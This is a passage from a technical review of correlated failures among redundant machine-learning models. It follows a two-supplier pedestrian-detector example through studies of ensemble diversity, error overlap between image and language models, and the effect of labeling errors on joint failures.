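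To guide the choice, they estimated the difficulty function as the share of the 132 networks that failed on each letter, and favored networks that succeeded on difficult letters. They also used two measures of diversity, one that is high if networks seldom fail on the same letter and another that is high if networks that fail together give different wrong answers. The best single network, which belonged to every chosen set, classified 88.6% of the test letters correctly.

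| What the nine networks maximized | Average network | Majority right | Outputs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on different letters | 79.8% | 85.9% | 93.0% |
| Different wrong answers | 69.9% | 81.6% | 93.5% |
| A combination of both | 67.0% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

Requiring a majority of the nine networks to be right did worse than using the best network alone. Partridge and Yates blamed the weak networks, the worst of which recognized only about a third of the letters. Averaging the networks' outputs for each possible letter did much better, probably because an unsure network has less influence on an average than on a vote.

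The car maker could average its two detectors' scores in the same way, but the system would no longer be a 1-out-of-2 system. If A's score for an obstacle is very low, the average can fall below the braking threshold even if B's score alone would have triggered braking. Partridge and Yates did not report how many letters all nine networks misread, which is the number that matters for a system that needs only one correct channel.

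Choosing networks after training can also make them look more diverse than they are. Suppose the car maker trains 20 candidates for channel B, tests each on 50 pedestrians that A missed, and keeps the candidate that misses the fewest. If all 20 have a true miss rate of 30% on such pedestrians and their results differ only by chance, the one it keeps will appear to miss about 18%. Partridge and Yates saw this effect when their networks looked slightly more diverse on the 16,000 letters used for selection than on the 4,000 test letters. A car maker has far fewer joint failures to count, so it would need to check the chosen network on fresh footage.

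### Training one network on the other's failures

A developer can also build the search for diversity into training itself. Gottschalk and colleagues did this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Whenever network j gives a wrong answer a, network i pays a penalty of

−log(1 − pᵢ(a)),

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that i gives to the same wrong answer. The penalty is small if i considers that answer unlikely and large if i is about to repeat the mistake. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts compared with the ordinary loss, which rewards correct answers.

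With 26 letters, network i can avoid the penalty by choosing a different wrong letter. This helps a voter detect the disagreement, but both networks are still wrong. With only two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", there is no other wrong answer to choose. One minus the probability of the wrong answer is the probability of the right one, so the penalty equals the ordinary loss for that example. Penalizing shared mistakes therefore gives more weight to the examples that the other detector gets wrong. At λ = 7.5, each of these examples counts 8.5 times as much as any other.

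On letters, a moderate penalty (λ around 7.5) lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. Gottschalk and colleagues describe this as the accuracy of the two networks' pooled outputs, but the starting value matches the 6.5% joint failure rate in the table above, so it probably counts the pair as right when either network is. If so, joint failures fell by about a seventh. The covariance fell by about one percentage point, and the product of the two networks' failure rates rose by about a quarter of a point because each network became slightly less accurate.

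Stronger penalties made the networks much less accurate. At λ = 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%. If the correlation was only just below 0.3, the joint failure rate would be close to 14%, more than twice the original rate. With five networks, a penalty of λ = 100 left one network at 91% accuracy and the others between 39% and 73%. The share of letters that all five misread was 7%, compared with 4% without the penalty. Another loss, which penalized the correlation itself, produced negative correlations but improved the group less than the milder approach did.

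For networks that estimate a number, mathematics explains why pushing them apart is rarely free. Brown and colleagues present a result by Krogh and Vedelsby for a group whose estimates are averaged. Writing fᵢ for each network's estimate, f̄ for the average estimate and d for the true value,

(f̄ − d)² = average of (fᵢ − d)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose two networks both estimate the distance to a pedestrian as 12 meters when it is 10, for a squared error of 4. If training pushes the estimates to 11 and 13, the variance rises from 0 to 1, but the members' average squared error rises from 4 to 5, so the group's error is still 4. Diversity reduces the group's error only if it moves the average estimate closer to the true distance.

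Brown and colleagues say that no equally simple formula exists for models that vote on labels. They report that Ludmila Kuncheva's experiments found no strong link between diversity measures and majority-vote accuracy.

Boosting, a much older method, trains networks in turn and gives more weight to examples that earlier networks got wrong. Brown and colleagues classify it as explicit diversity because it deliberately adjusts each network's training data, whereas methods such as random resampling create diversity implicitly. This distinction resembles the one between forced and natural diversity. Brown and colleagues cite a comparison by Margineantu and Dietterich in which boosting produced more diverse classifiers than random resampling, but with a clear trade-off between diversity and individual accuracy.

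A car maker that trained detector B on A's failures would have to collect them from labeled footage that A has never seen. A has usually learned its own training examples well, so its failures there are few and may not resemble its failures on the road. Some of the apparent failures in the new footage would be A's correct answers to mislabeled images. Giving these images extra weight would teach B the annotators' mistakes, such as missing a person whom A had correctly detected.

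### Different views of the same object

Separate training data does not help when an image lacks the necessary information, so Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether different views would help. They took three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits, rotated each one to five angles, flattened each rotated digit into an ordinary image, and trained one network per angle.

The average correlation between the networks' failures was about 0.25, far below the 0.67 for five networks trained separately on identical images of letters. The individual networks misread 18% to 30% of the digits, and all five failed together on about 3%. Using five views cut failures to about a sixth of those with the best single view. For the letters, using five networks with identical inputs cut failures by about half.

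The five views were still not independent. If they had been, all five networks would have misread the same digit only about 0.09% of the time. Much of the drop in correlation again comes from higher failure rates. At an average failure rate of 25%, a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a covariance of 4.5%, compared with about 5.5% for the letters. Two networks that see different views fail together about 1.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, compared with about eight times for two networks that see identical letters.

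The comparison between letters and digits is only rough because the tasks also differ in other ways. The three-dimensional collection has only 10,000 training examples, and flattening a digit removes information. Gottschalk and colleagues did not report results for five networks that all saw the digits from the same angle. That comparison would have separated the effect of the different views from the effect of a harder task. Adding the penalty for shared mistakes did not improve the five-view system.

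Varying the inputs also helped in other experiments. Brown and colleagues cite Duin and Tax, who found that applying one type of classifier to several feature sets gave better combined results than applying several types to one set. Machida got a similar benefit without training a second model, by slightly changing the test images, for example by shifting pixels or adding noise. Only 42 of the 10,000 digits were misclassified in every version, compared with 66 that all three of his learning methods misclassified. He recommends trying this before adding another model.

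Doran and Reif took the 11 images of the digit 8 that one network had misread and rotated each through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network recognized each image at some angle, and recognized ten of them at a rotation of about 20 degrees. However, Doran and Reif knew in advance that the answer was 8. Their experiment does not show how many correctly read digits the network would misread after the same rotation, or how often it would read another digit as an 8. A pedestrian detector that checked many altered copies of each image and braked if any of them seemed to show a person would raise false alarms for the same reason.

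Real sensors can differ much more than two views of a digit. Radar measures reflected radio waves and a thermal camera measures heat, so a person in a dark coat at dusk may be difficult for an ordinary camera and easy for a thermal one. That would directly lower the covariance over encounters. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van would still be difficult for both cameras. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to combinations of cameras, radar and laser sensors, and conclude only that using data from different sources does not guarantee independence.

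### What larger networks may change

The direct tests of separate training data above, from 2020 and 2021, all use networks that are tiny by current standards. Those in the CIFAR-10 experiment misclassified 28% to 34% of the photographs, while the best large networks now misclassify about 1% or less. The experiments on separate halves therefore can't show how much separate data would help these large networks.

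Greater accuracy alone does not seem to eliminate the correlation. The convolutional networks that Doran and Reif trained on all the digits failed on only 0.4% to 0.5% of the test images, yet their failures had correlations of 0.53 to 0.67. If two detectors each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures had a correlation of 0.58, the second would catch only about 42% of the pedestrians the first missed.

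Among larger networks, convolutional networks and transformers differ more than the small networks did. Disagreement still has a drawback, as the results for trios on ImageNet show. But those networks varied in design, so the comparison does not test whether separate training data would help them.

Two other differences limit what the car maker can learn from these experiments. The networks assign one label to a whole image, while a pedestrian detector also has to find the person, often at a distance and over several frames. Random halves of one collection also share all its biases, so they are a weak test of what suppliers might gain by collecting data in different places. Training many pairs of full-sized detectors on separately collected footage would test this directly but would be very expensive. Models that different organizations have already built are a cheaper source of evidence,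 though nobody controlled how their training data differed.

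## Error overlap among many independently built models

Some public leaderboards record each model's answer to every test question, so researchers can count joint failures across hundreds of models from many organizations.

### Estimating difficulty from a population of models

The natural estimate of an input's difficulty, θ(x), is the share of models that fail on it. Jiang and colleagues estimated difficulty this way for networks trained with a single recipe, whereas a population of published models contains whatever developers chose to build.

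Estimating the joint failure probability, E[θ(X)²], takes slightly more care. Squaring each input's share and averaging the squares gives too high a figure, because a square also pairs each model with itself. Counting only pairs of different models avoids this. If k of m models fail on an input, the share of pairs in which both fail is

k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

For each input, we can compute the share of model pairs in which both models fail. The average of this share over all inputs estimates how often two models fail together. For example, a car maker that tests five detectors on the same 1,000 pedestrians can compute, for each pedestrian, the share of the ten detector pairs in which both detectors miss that pedestrian, then average the 1,000 shares.

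| Detectors that miss the pedestrian | Pedestrians | Estimated difficulty | Share of pairs that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All five | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The average detector misses 18 pedestrians, and the average pair jointly misses 11, compared with 0.3 if failures were independent. Ten of those 11 are pedestrians that all five detectors missed. Squaring the share of detectors that missed each pedestrian and summing the results would have given 12.4 instead of 11, because that method also pairs each detector with itself.

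With few models, the estimate of a single input's difficulty is rough. A pedestrian with a difficulty of 0.05 has a 77% chance of being seen by all five detectors, which would give an estimated difficulty of zero. The average over many pedestrians is more reliable if the models are independent draws from the process of interest and the test inputs follow the demand profile. Published models seldom meet the first condition, and public benchmarks seldom meet the second.

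If the models were built with different recipes, the researcher can estimate a separate difficulty function for each recipe. The covariance between two recipes' difficulty functions then shows whether combining the recipes would reduce coincident failures.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to correct for this. It starts from the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would have an expected overlap of a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Error consistency, κ, is the excess over that figure as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

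κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The invented pairs below show why the correction matters.

| | Two strong models | Two weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 95% | 70% |
| Observed overlap | 92% | 82% |
| Expected overlap | 90.5% | 58% |
| Error consistency, κ | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Both wrong | 1% | 21% |
| Both wrong if independent | 0.25% | 9% |

The strong models have higher raw overlap but lower κ than the weak ones. When two models are equally accurate, κ equals the failure correlation ρ, so the earlier formula converts it into a joint failure probability. κ is no substitute for that probability, because the strong models fail together four times as often as independence predicts and the weak ones only 2.3 times as often, despite their higher κ.

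A second correction applies when there are several ways to be wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model gets 20 wrong, both are wrong on ten, and on six of those ten they choose the same wrong option. Independent models that chose wrong options at random would, on average, both be wrong on four questions and make the same mistake on about one. A system that needs only one of the models to be right would fail on all ten questions. A system that compares the two answers and refers the question to a person when they differ would catch four of those ten and miss six.

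*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that error consistency ignores whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Other measures count only identical mistakes. The number of cases where both models are wrong equals the number of identical mistakes for a detector that reports "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", but the two numbers differ for most published results on language models.

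### Image classifiers trained on the same images

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with one another and with people. The test images included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture. Errors were more consistent between networks than between people. The highest error consistency (κ = 0.793) was between two networks from different design families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

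The networks' errors had little in common with people's. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between a standard network and a person. If difficulty depended only on the images, people and networks would have struggled with the same ones. Much of the networks' difficulty therefore came from something they shared, and all of them were trained on ImageNet.

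Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, estimated how difficulty varies across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They trained 13 versions of a small network, varying the optimizer, the random starting weights, the order of the images, the architecture and other factors. All 13 networks classified the same 48.2% of the images correctly, and all 13 failed on another 14.3%, or about 7,000 images. If networks with the same average accuracy of 69% had failed independently, all 13 would have been expected to fail together on less than one image.

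Error consistency (κ) was around 0.7 whichever aspect of training changed, including when two networks were trained on separate halves of ImageNet. That last result agrees with the small effect of splitting data in the experiments on letters and photographs. At this accuracy, a κ of 0.7 means that two networks both fail on about 25% of images, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The second network correctly classifies only about a fifth of the images that the first gets wrong.

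Meding and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 models chosen to be much less alike, including a transformer, a recurrent network, a network trained to resist deliberate tampering with its inputs, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. For 46.0% of the images, at least ten of the 11 models were right, and for 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. Reproducing the results for the 13 small networks took a U-shaped distribution of difficulty, with most images near 0 or 1. A smooth decline from many easy images to a few hard ones could not reproduce them. For a given average failure rate, the U shape produces the most joint failures in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

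After removing the images that all the networks got right or all got wrong, Meding and colleagues found that κ fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They took this as evidence that some networks had learned independent decision rules. But the removal itself lowers κ, because it deletes only images on which the networks agree. With three networks, exactly one disagrees with the other two on each remaining image, so the average pair would agree on only a third of the images even if the networks were independent. With 11 or 13 networks, the removal still lowers κ, but by less. The filtered result also doesn't describe deployment, where a car, for example, will still encounter pedestrians that are difficult to detect.

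Some difficulty does come from the images. Meding and colleagues generated random-noise images in 100 classes that differed only in how strongly the pixels varied. Neighboring classes became harder to tell apart as the variation grew, and differently trained networks again failed on the same images. For ImageNet, nine people looked at pairs of photographs, one that every network classified correctly and one that every network misclassified, and picked out the harder one 81% of the time. The networks were more likely to misclassify photographs with several objects, no clear main subject or an odd presentation. People can often predict which images a network will misclassify, even though they would not make the same mistakes themselves.

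### Image classifiers trained on different images

Those networks were mostly trained on ImageNet. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, asked whether models trained more differently make less correlated errors. Their 82 models included several trained on data that other teams had gathered separately. They compared each model with the same base network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the main analysis, they kept only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that a weaker model could not look more diverse just by making more mistakes.

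They reported the share of images on which exactly one of the two models was right, but did not tabulate the share on which both were wrong. Subtracting the first share from the sum of the two failure rates and halving the result gives the second. The last three columns below come from this calculation, which uses 76.2% as the base network's accuracy.

| Second model | Trained on | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | ρ |
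|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new starting weights | ImageNet | 8.5% | 19.6% | 5.7% | 0.77 |
| SimCLR, a different training objective | ImageNet | 12.8% | 17.7% | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | ImageNet | 14.7% | 17.3% | 6.1% | 0.60 |
| CLIP-S | Images with text, then ImageNet labels | 16.9% | 15.6% | 5.8% | 0.54 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Images with text | 21.4% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 0.41 |
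| ALIGN, zero-shot | Images with text | 23.0% | 12.7% | 5.8% | 0.37 |

A zero-shot model classifies an image by matching it to the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet's labeled examples. The two zero-shot models share the fewest failures with the base network. ALIGN correctly classifies 47% of the images that the base network gets wrong, compared with 18% for a second copy of that network. This is the strongest evidence from published models that deliberately training a model differently reduces joint failures.

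Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors of such pairs as "increasingly uncorrelated", but the errors are still far from independent. ALIGN and the base network disagree 23% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would disagree about 36%. The two also fail together more than twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

The same source also shows that a less correlated pair of models can fail together more often. Fitting a final layer to ImageNet's labels raised CLIP-L's accuracy from 76.6% to 85.0%. Its failure correlation with the base network rose from 0.41 to 0.50, but the share of images on which both were wrong fell from 12.9% to 11.2%. ALIGN changed in the same way. Learning from the same labels made the models' failures more correlated, but it corrected enough mistakes to reduce the number of images on which both failed.

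It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the data. CLIP and ALIGN differ from the base network in their training objective and architecture as well as their images. Two further comparisons suggest that the data played a part:

- BiT, a model that Google trained on its own labeled image collection, JFT, before adapting it to ImageNet, has a failure correlation of 0.53 with the base network. EfficientNet-B3, which learned from ImageNet labels alone and is almost as accurate, has 0.67. Both learned from labeled images, so the training objective is less likely to explain the difference, though their architectures differ too.
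- CLIP-S did better than the base network on human-made objects and worse on plants and animals. It showed the same strengths and weaknesses relative to SimCLR, whose training objective resembles CLIP's but whose images came from ImageNet. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's separately collected data caused this.

The Littlewood–Miller model requires forced diversity to produce this pattern of strength on one kind of image and weakness on another. As with the partial specialists, though, the difference was too small to make the failures independent. Low-accuracy models could still improve combined accuracy. Adding a zero-shot CLIP-S that was only 63.3% accurate to the base network raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

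### Language models

Two 2025 studies extended these comparisons to language models on a much larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used stored answers from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford. Both use multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, and HELM questions have four.

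Their main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not show how often both are wrong, which a designer of redundant systems needs to know. For a pair of models with average accuracy and different developers, their regressions also predict how often the models agree across all questions and how often they agree when at least one is wrong. These three rates are enough to work out, at least roughly, the probability that both are wrong.

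| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if they guessed among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Both wrong (estimate) | 41% | 16% |
| Both wrong if independent (estimate) | 29% | 8% |
| Failure correlation (estimate) | 0.45 | 0.40 |

On HELM, the second model correctly answers about 43% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 71% of all questions. Adding it helps, but much less than it would if the two models failed independently.

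Models from different companies chose the same wrong answers only modestly less often than models from the same company. On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, the company effect was 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their mistakes almost 14 points more often.

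Models from different companies can also be closely related. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and a model from Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They knew of no public statement directly linking the two models. A car maker that bought one detector from each of two such companies might unknowingly have two copies of nearly the same network.

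Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates the models' similarity, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' scores. If the human rating is unusually low, both models appear to rate too high. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so their rejection by every firm is not necessarily a joint failure.

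### Does overlap grow with capability?

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. Their measure has the same form as κ but uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. They calculated expected agreement by assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so that similarities among one developer's models would not account for the result.

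Similarity increased with accuracy on both collections, and in each of the 14 subjects of the larger one. Along with the HELM result, this suggests that better models make more similar mistakes. They don't necessarily fail together more often, since each one also makes fewer mistakes. In the contest-programming experiment of Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, the strongest models had the least correlated failures.

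Part of the increase may come from the questions that good models still get wrong. If a question's official answer is wrong, excellent models that choose the right answer appear to make the same mistake, while weak models give varied answers. As accuracy rises, faulty questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors, so models agree more often on their errors even if they have nothing in common. A tempting wrong option can have the same effect by attracting models that understand the question well enough to find it plausible. Random guessing among the wrong options is therefore too low a baseline, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

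Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained the trend by grouping questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Similarity was roughly constant across the groups, rising slightly for the hardest questions. The hardest questions alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the trend, but faulty or tempting options, which can occur at any difficulty, could still have contributed.

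Goel and colleagues also found some evidence of common influences. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers train further on examples of requests and good responses. A Falcon model and a Llama model of similar size and accuracy had a similarity of 0.042 before this training and 0.173 after it. They suggest that different developers used similar instruction datasets. Replacing the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer with one of a different architecture, Mamba, lowered the similarity with Llama to 0.067. They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, but its effect in this comparison was not small.

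Error overlap also affects tests in which one model grades another. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts any mistake that it would also make. Back-to-back testing likewise misses mistakes that the systems being compared share.

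### Shared difficulty and shared influence

These studies all measure overlap among existing models, so they cannot fully explain its cause. In Salako and Strigini's notation, the difficulty of an input depends on C, everything that the developments share. The developers of published models may have learned from the same web pages, started from the same pretrained weights and tuned their models to the same benchmarks. The fraction of models that fail on an input therefore estimates θ(x, c) only for the shared choices that developers happened to make. It cannot be used to estimate how difficult the input would have been under different choices.

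Many of the 349 models in the Hugging Face collection are adaptations of a few existing base models. Kim and colleagues accounted for shared architecture, company and size, but could not account for shared training text because their data did not include it. As with the AI-written programs, a question that every model gets wrong may be hard in itself, or the models may be repeating an error that is common on the web.

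Developers usually publish their more successful attempts, and Kim and colleagues drew their Hugging Face sample from the 500 most accurate models. This selection leaves out many models that the same processes could have produced, so the average joint failure rate of the remaining models may differ from that of two new models.

Comparisons with documented differences in training data come closest to separating the two causes. But Meding and colleagues used two halves of one collection, ImageNet, and the separately collected images that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues studied came with other changes in training. Isolating the effect of independent sourcing would require training several networks of one design on each of several separately collected and labeled datasets, then comparing joint failures within and between the groups. A car maker could run this experiment on its suppliers' footage,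 using small detectors to limit the cost, before relying on separate sourcing in a safety argument.

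## Labels: shared difficulty and deliberately different labeling

A detector learns what a pedestrian is from the boxes that annotators draw, so labels can make two detectors fail together even if their suppliers filmed different streets. Wrong labels raise the difficulty θ(x) of the encounters on which annotators tend to err. The labeling convention (the rules annotators follow) also determines what each detector treats as a pedestrian, so a detector can reproduce its labels perfectly and still miss someone the car should brake for.

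### One rule in two guidelines

Suppose the car maker sends both suppliers the same guideline, which leaves anyone with less than 40 pixels of visible height unlabeled. The rule spares annotators disputes over distant figures too small to make out clearly, but it also excludes a nearby child whose head just shows above the hood of a parked car. Training treats every part of a frame without a box as background, so it penalizes both networks for detecting that child, and both learn to ignore such people.

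In the invented numbers below, barely visible people and figures at dusk each account for 2,000 encounters per million. The size rule raises the difficulty of barely visible people from 0.05 to 0.9. Figures at dusk have a difficulty of 0.4 for both channels because both annotation teams often overlook them. Every other encounter has a difficulty of 0.001.

| Size rule appears in | Joint misses of barely visible people | Joint misses at dusk | Other joint misses | Total per million |
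|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both guidelines | 1,620 | 320 | 1 | 1,941 |
| A's guideline only | 90 | 320 | 1 | 411 |
| Neither guideline | 5 | 320 | 1 | 326 |

Dropping the rule from one guideline removes almost four-fifths of the joint misses, but having two authors does not guarantee that either will drop it. If each author independently has a 30% chance of including the rule, both guidelines contain it in 9% of projects, compared with 30% when one author writes both. In Salako and Strigini's formula, a shared author adds to the covariance over shared influences. The 320 joint misses at dusk belong to the covariance over encounters, so they remain whoever writes the guidelines. Even without the rule, the pair fails together about 90 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

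Suppliers can also adopt the same labeling rule without any contact with each other. The criteria for labeling vehicles in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, require at least 20% of a vehicle to be visible, in line with the instructions for nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Two suppliers who borrowed this threshold would both leave vehicles below it unlabeled.

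### How scattered mistakes become a shared blind spot

Random labeling mistakes do less harm than one might expect. *Who Said What* (2017) describes a network that learned to read handwritten digits from labels of which 80% were wrong. It misread 8.23% of the test digits, compared with 1.01% after training on correct labels. The correct label was still the most common one for each digit, because the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. For example, 20% of the images of a 3 were labeled 3, and about 9% were labeled as each of the other digits.

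Mistakes that recur on the same kind of input do not cancel out in this way. Suppose annotators overlook 60% of figures in dark clothes at dusk. An ideal detector trained on plenty of footage learns that such a figure has a 40% chance of being labeled with a box. If it reports only figures with a chance above 50%, it misses all of them. Two annotators working independently would both overlook the same figure only 36% of the time, but two detectors trained on their separate labels would both miss practically every such figure. This happens even if the teams label different footage, as long as each overlooks more than half of such figures.

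Real networks don't match this calculation exactly, but it shows which remedies are worth trying. Lowering the threshold to 30% recovers the figures at dusk but adds false alarms elsewhere. Each supplier could also have two annotators label every frame and keep a box if either drew one, which raises the share of these figures with a box from 40% to 64%. Keeping only the boxes that both annotators drew, as a careful supplier might well do to remove doubtful ones, would lower the share to 16% and make the blind spot worse.

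Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025) found in *D-semble* that real mislabeling is concentrated in this way. They used a statistical tool to estimate which categories of CIFAR-10 photographs annotators had confused, and estimated that 385 cats were labeled "dog" and only 27 "truck". To simulate poorer labeling, they scaled up the same pattern until 30% of all labels were wrong, which left 1,724 cats labeled "cat" and 1,652 labeled "dog". With a few more errors, "dog" would have been the most common label for a cat, and any model that learned the labels accurately would have classified cats as dogs.

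### Whether people and networks find the same inputs hard

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 judgments on each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on single labels did not reproduce how participants divided their answers. For some images, the best network and most participants chose the same category but differed systematically over the alternatives. Networks trained on the full distribution of human answers matched human uncertainty more closely and were much less confident when wrong.

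Together with the earlier comparisons, this suggests that the images people find hard partly overlap with the images networks find hard. People can often tell which of two photographs a network will misclassify, but networks also fail on many images that people read easily. Better labels can help most on images that are hard for both, because there the network has to learn a hard distinction from unreliably labeled examples.

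Label errors are more common on inputs where networks' predictions conflict with the label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for mistakes. They flagged examples where a trained model's predictions differed from the label, then asked five online workers to judge each one. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. Experts also reviewed a sample of ImageNet photographs, both flagged and unflagged, and found a problem with the label of 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. The label was clearly wrong, meaning the experts settled on a different one, for 18% of the flagged images and 3% of the others.

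Some apparent joint failures are therefore correct answers. Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong or disputed labels among the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two of Doran and Reif's networks shared 24 errors on that test set, and up to 15 of these may come from those labels. The remaining nine would still far exceed the 0.2 expected if the networks failed independently.

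Better networks may also copy annotators' habits more closely. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, came first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. If this holds generally, two suppliers who improve their detectors on labels with the same systematic errors will make the detectors fail more alike. However, the image set favors networks that tend to agree with ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, because Northcutt and colleagues used ResNet-50 to pick out the suspect images.

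### Voting among networks trained on faulty labels

Chan, Narayanan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether diverse networks can make up for bad labels (*Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, 2021). They replaced a random share of training labels with wrong ones, trained seven networks of different designs on the altered data, and took a majority vote.

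| Test images | Correct labels: best single network | Correct labels: vote | 30% wrong labels: best single network | 30% wrong labels: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.8% | 90.3% | 72.7% | 79.9% |
| German traffic signs | 94.7% | 92.4% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

The vote did worse than the best single network when the labels were correct, but better on all three collections when 30% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that different designs react differently to random labeling mistakes. The vote stopped helping when 80% of the labels were wrong. When the majority was wrong, the networks tended to choose different wrong answers, so a voter could often have detected a problem, though this does not help with missed pedestrians.

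The result carries over to object detection, at least for injected faults. In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023) injected five kinds of fault, including missing bounding boxes, into the labels of two road-traffic datasets and one medical X-ray dataset. Ensembles that mixed two types of detector were the most robust to these faults. They averaged 34% better than single detectors on a score that penalizes confusion between unrelated objects most heavily.

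Chan and colleagues (2025) used the uneven pattern of confusions described above. They built trios of networks that differed in design, in the random subset of data used for training, or in the stage of training at which they saved each network. None of the three methods was consistently best. Differences in design did best overall, but the comparison favored them because it set the best of 35 trios against the best of seven for each of the other methods. On CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-category accuracies) differed by as much as 0.38 between the best and worst mixed-design trios.

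These experiments differ from the car maker's problem in two ways. All the networks in a group learned from one set of labels, so nothing represents a second supplier with its own annotators. The injected mistakes also fell at random within each category, whereas annotators labeling dusk images make mistakes on the figures that the camera barely recorded. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2024) state in *Harnessing Explainability to Improve ML Ensemble Resilience* that ensembles are resilient when their members "behave independently during inference". Systematic labeling errors undermine that condition. In *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, Chan (2026) still lists cases where wrong members outvote right ones as an obstacle to using ensembles in safety-critical systems.

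### Changing the definition

Since separate annotators can repeat each other's mistakes, the car maker could order the two suppliers to label in different ways.

| What differs between the channels | Mistakes it can separate | Mistakes the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the object | People whom one definition leaves out | Figures that no annotator notices |
| Question put to annotators | Oversights caused by one way of working | Figures with too little detail to judge |
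| Labels from laser measurements | Figures too dark for annotators to notice | Distant people who reflect too few laser points |
| Labels from later frames | Figures that are small or dim at first | People who never come into clear view |

The best evidence on definitions comes from Chan, Li and colleagues at the University of Warwick, who are separate from the British Columbia group. They relabeled the vehicles in 1,449 frames of driving footage in three ways. Under strict criteria, they boxed only the visible part of each vehicle and skipped any smaller than 15 by 15 pixels or less than 20% visible. Under loose criteria, an annotator boxed every vehicle they could identify. For the third version, they kept the original labels except for boxes that contained no visible vehicle. They trained three types of detector on each version and on the original labels, for a total of 12 networks.

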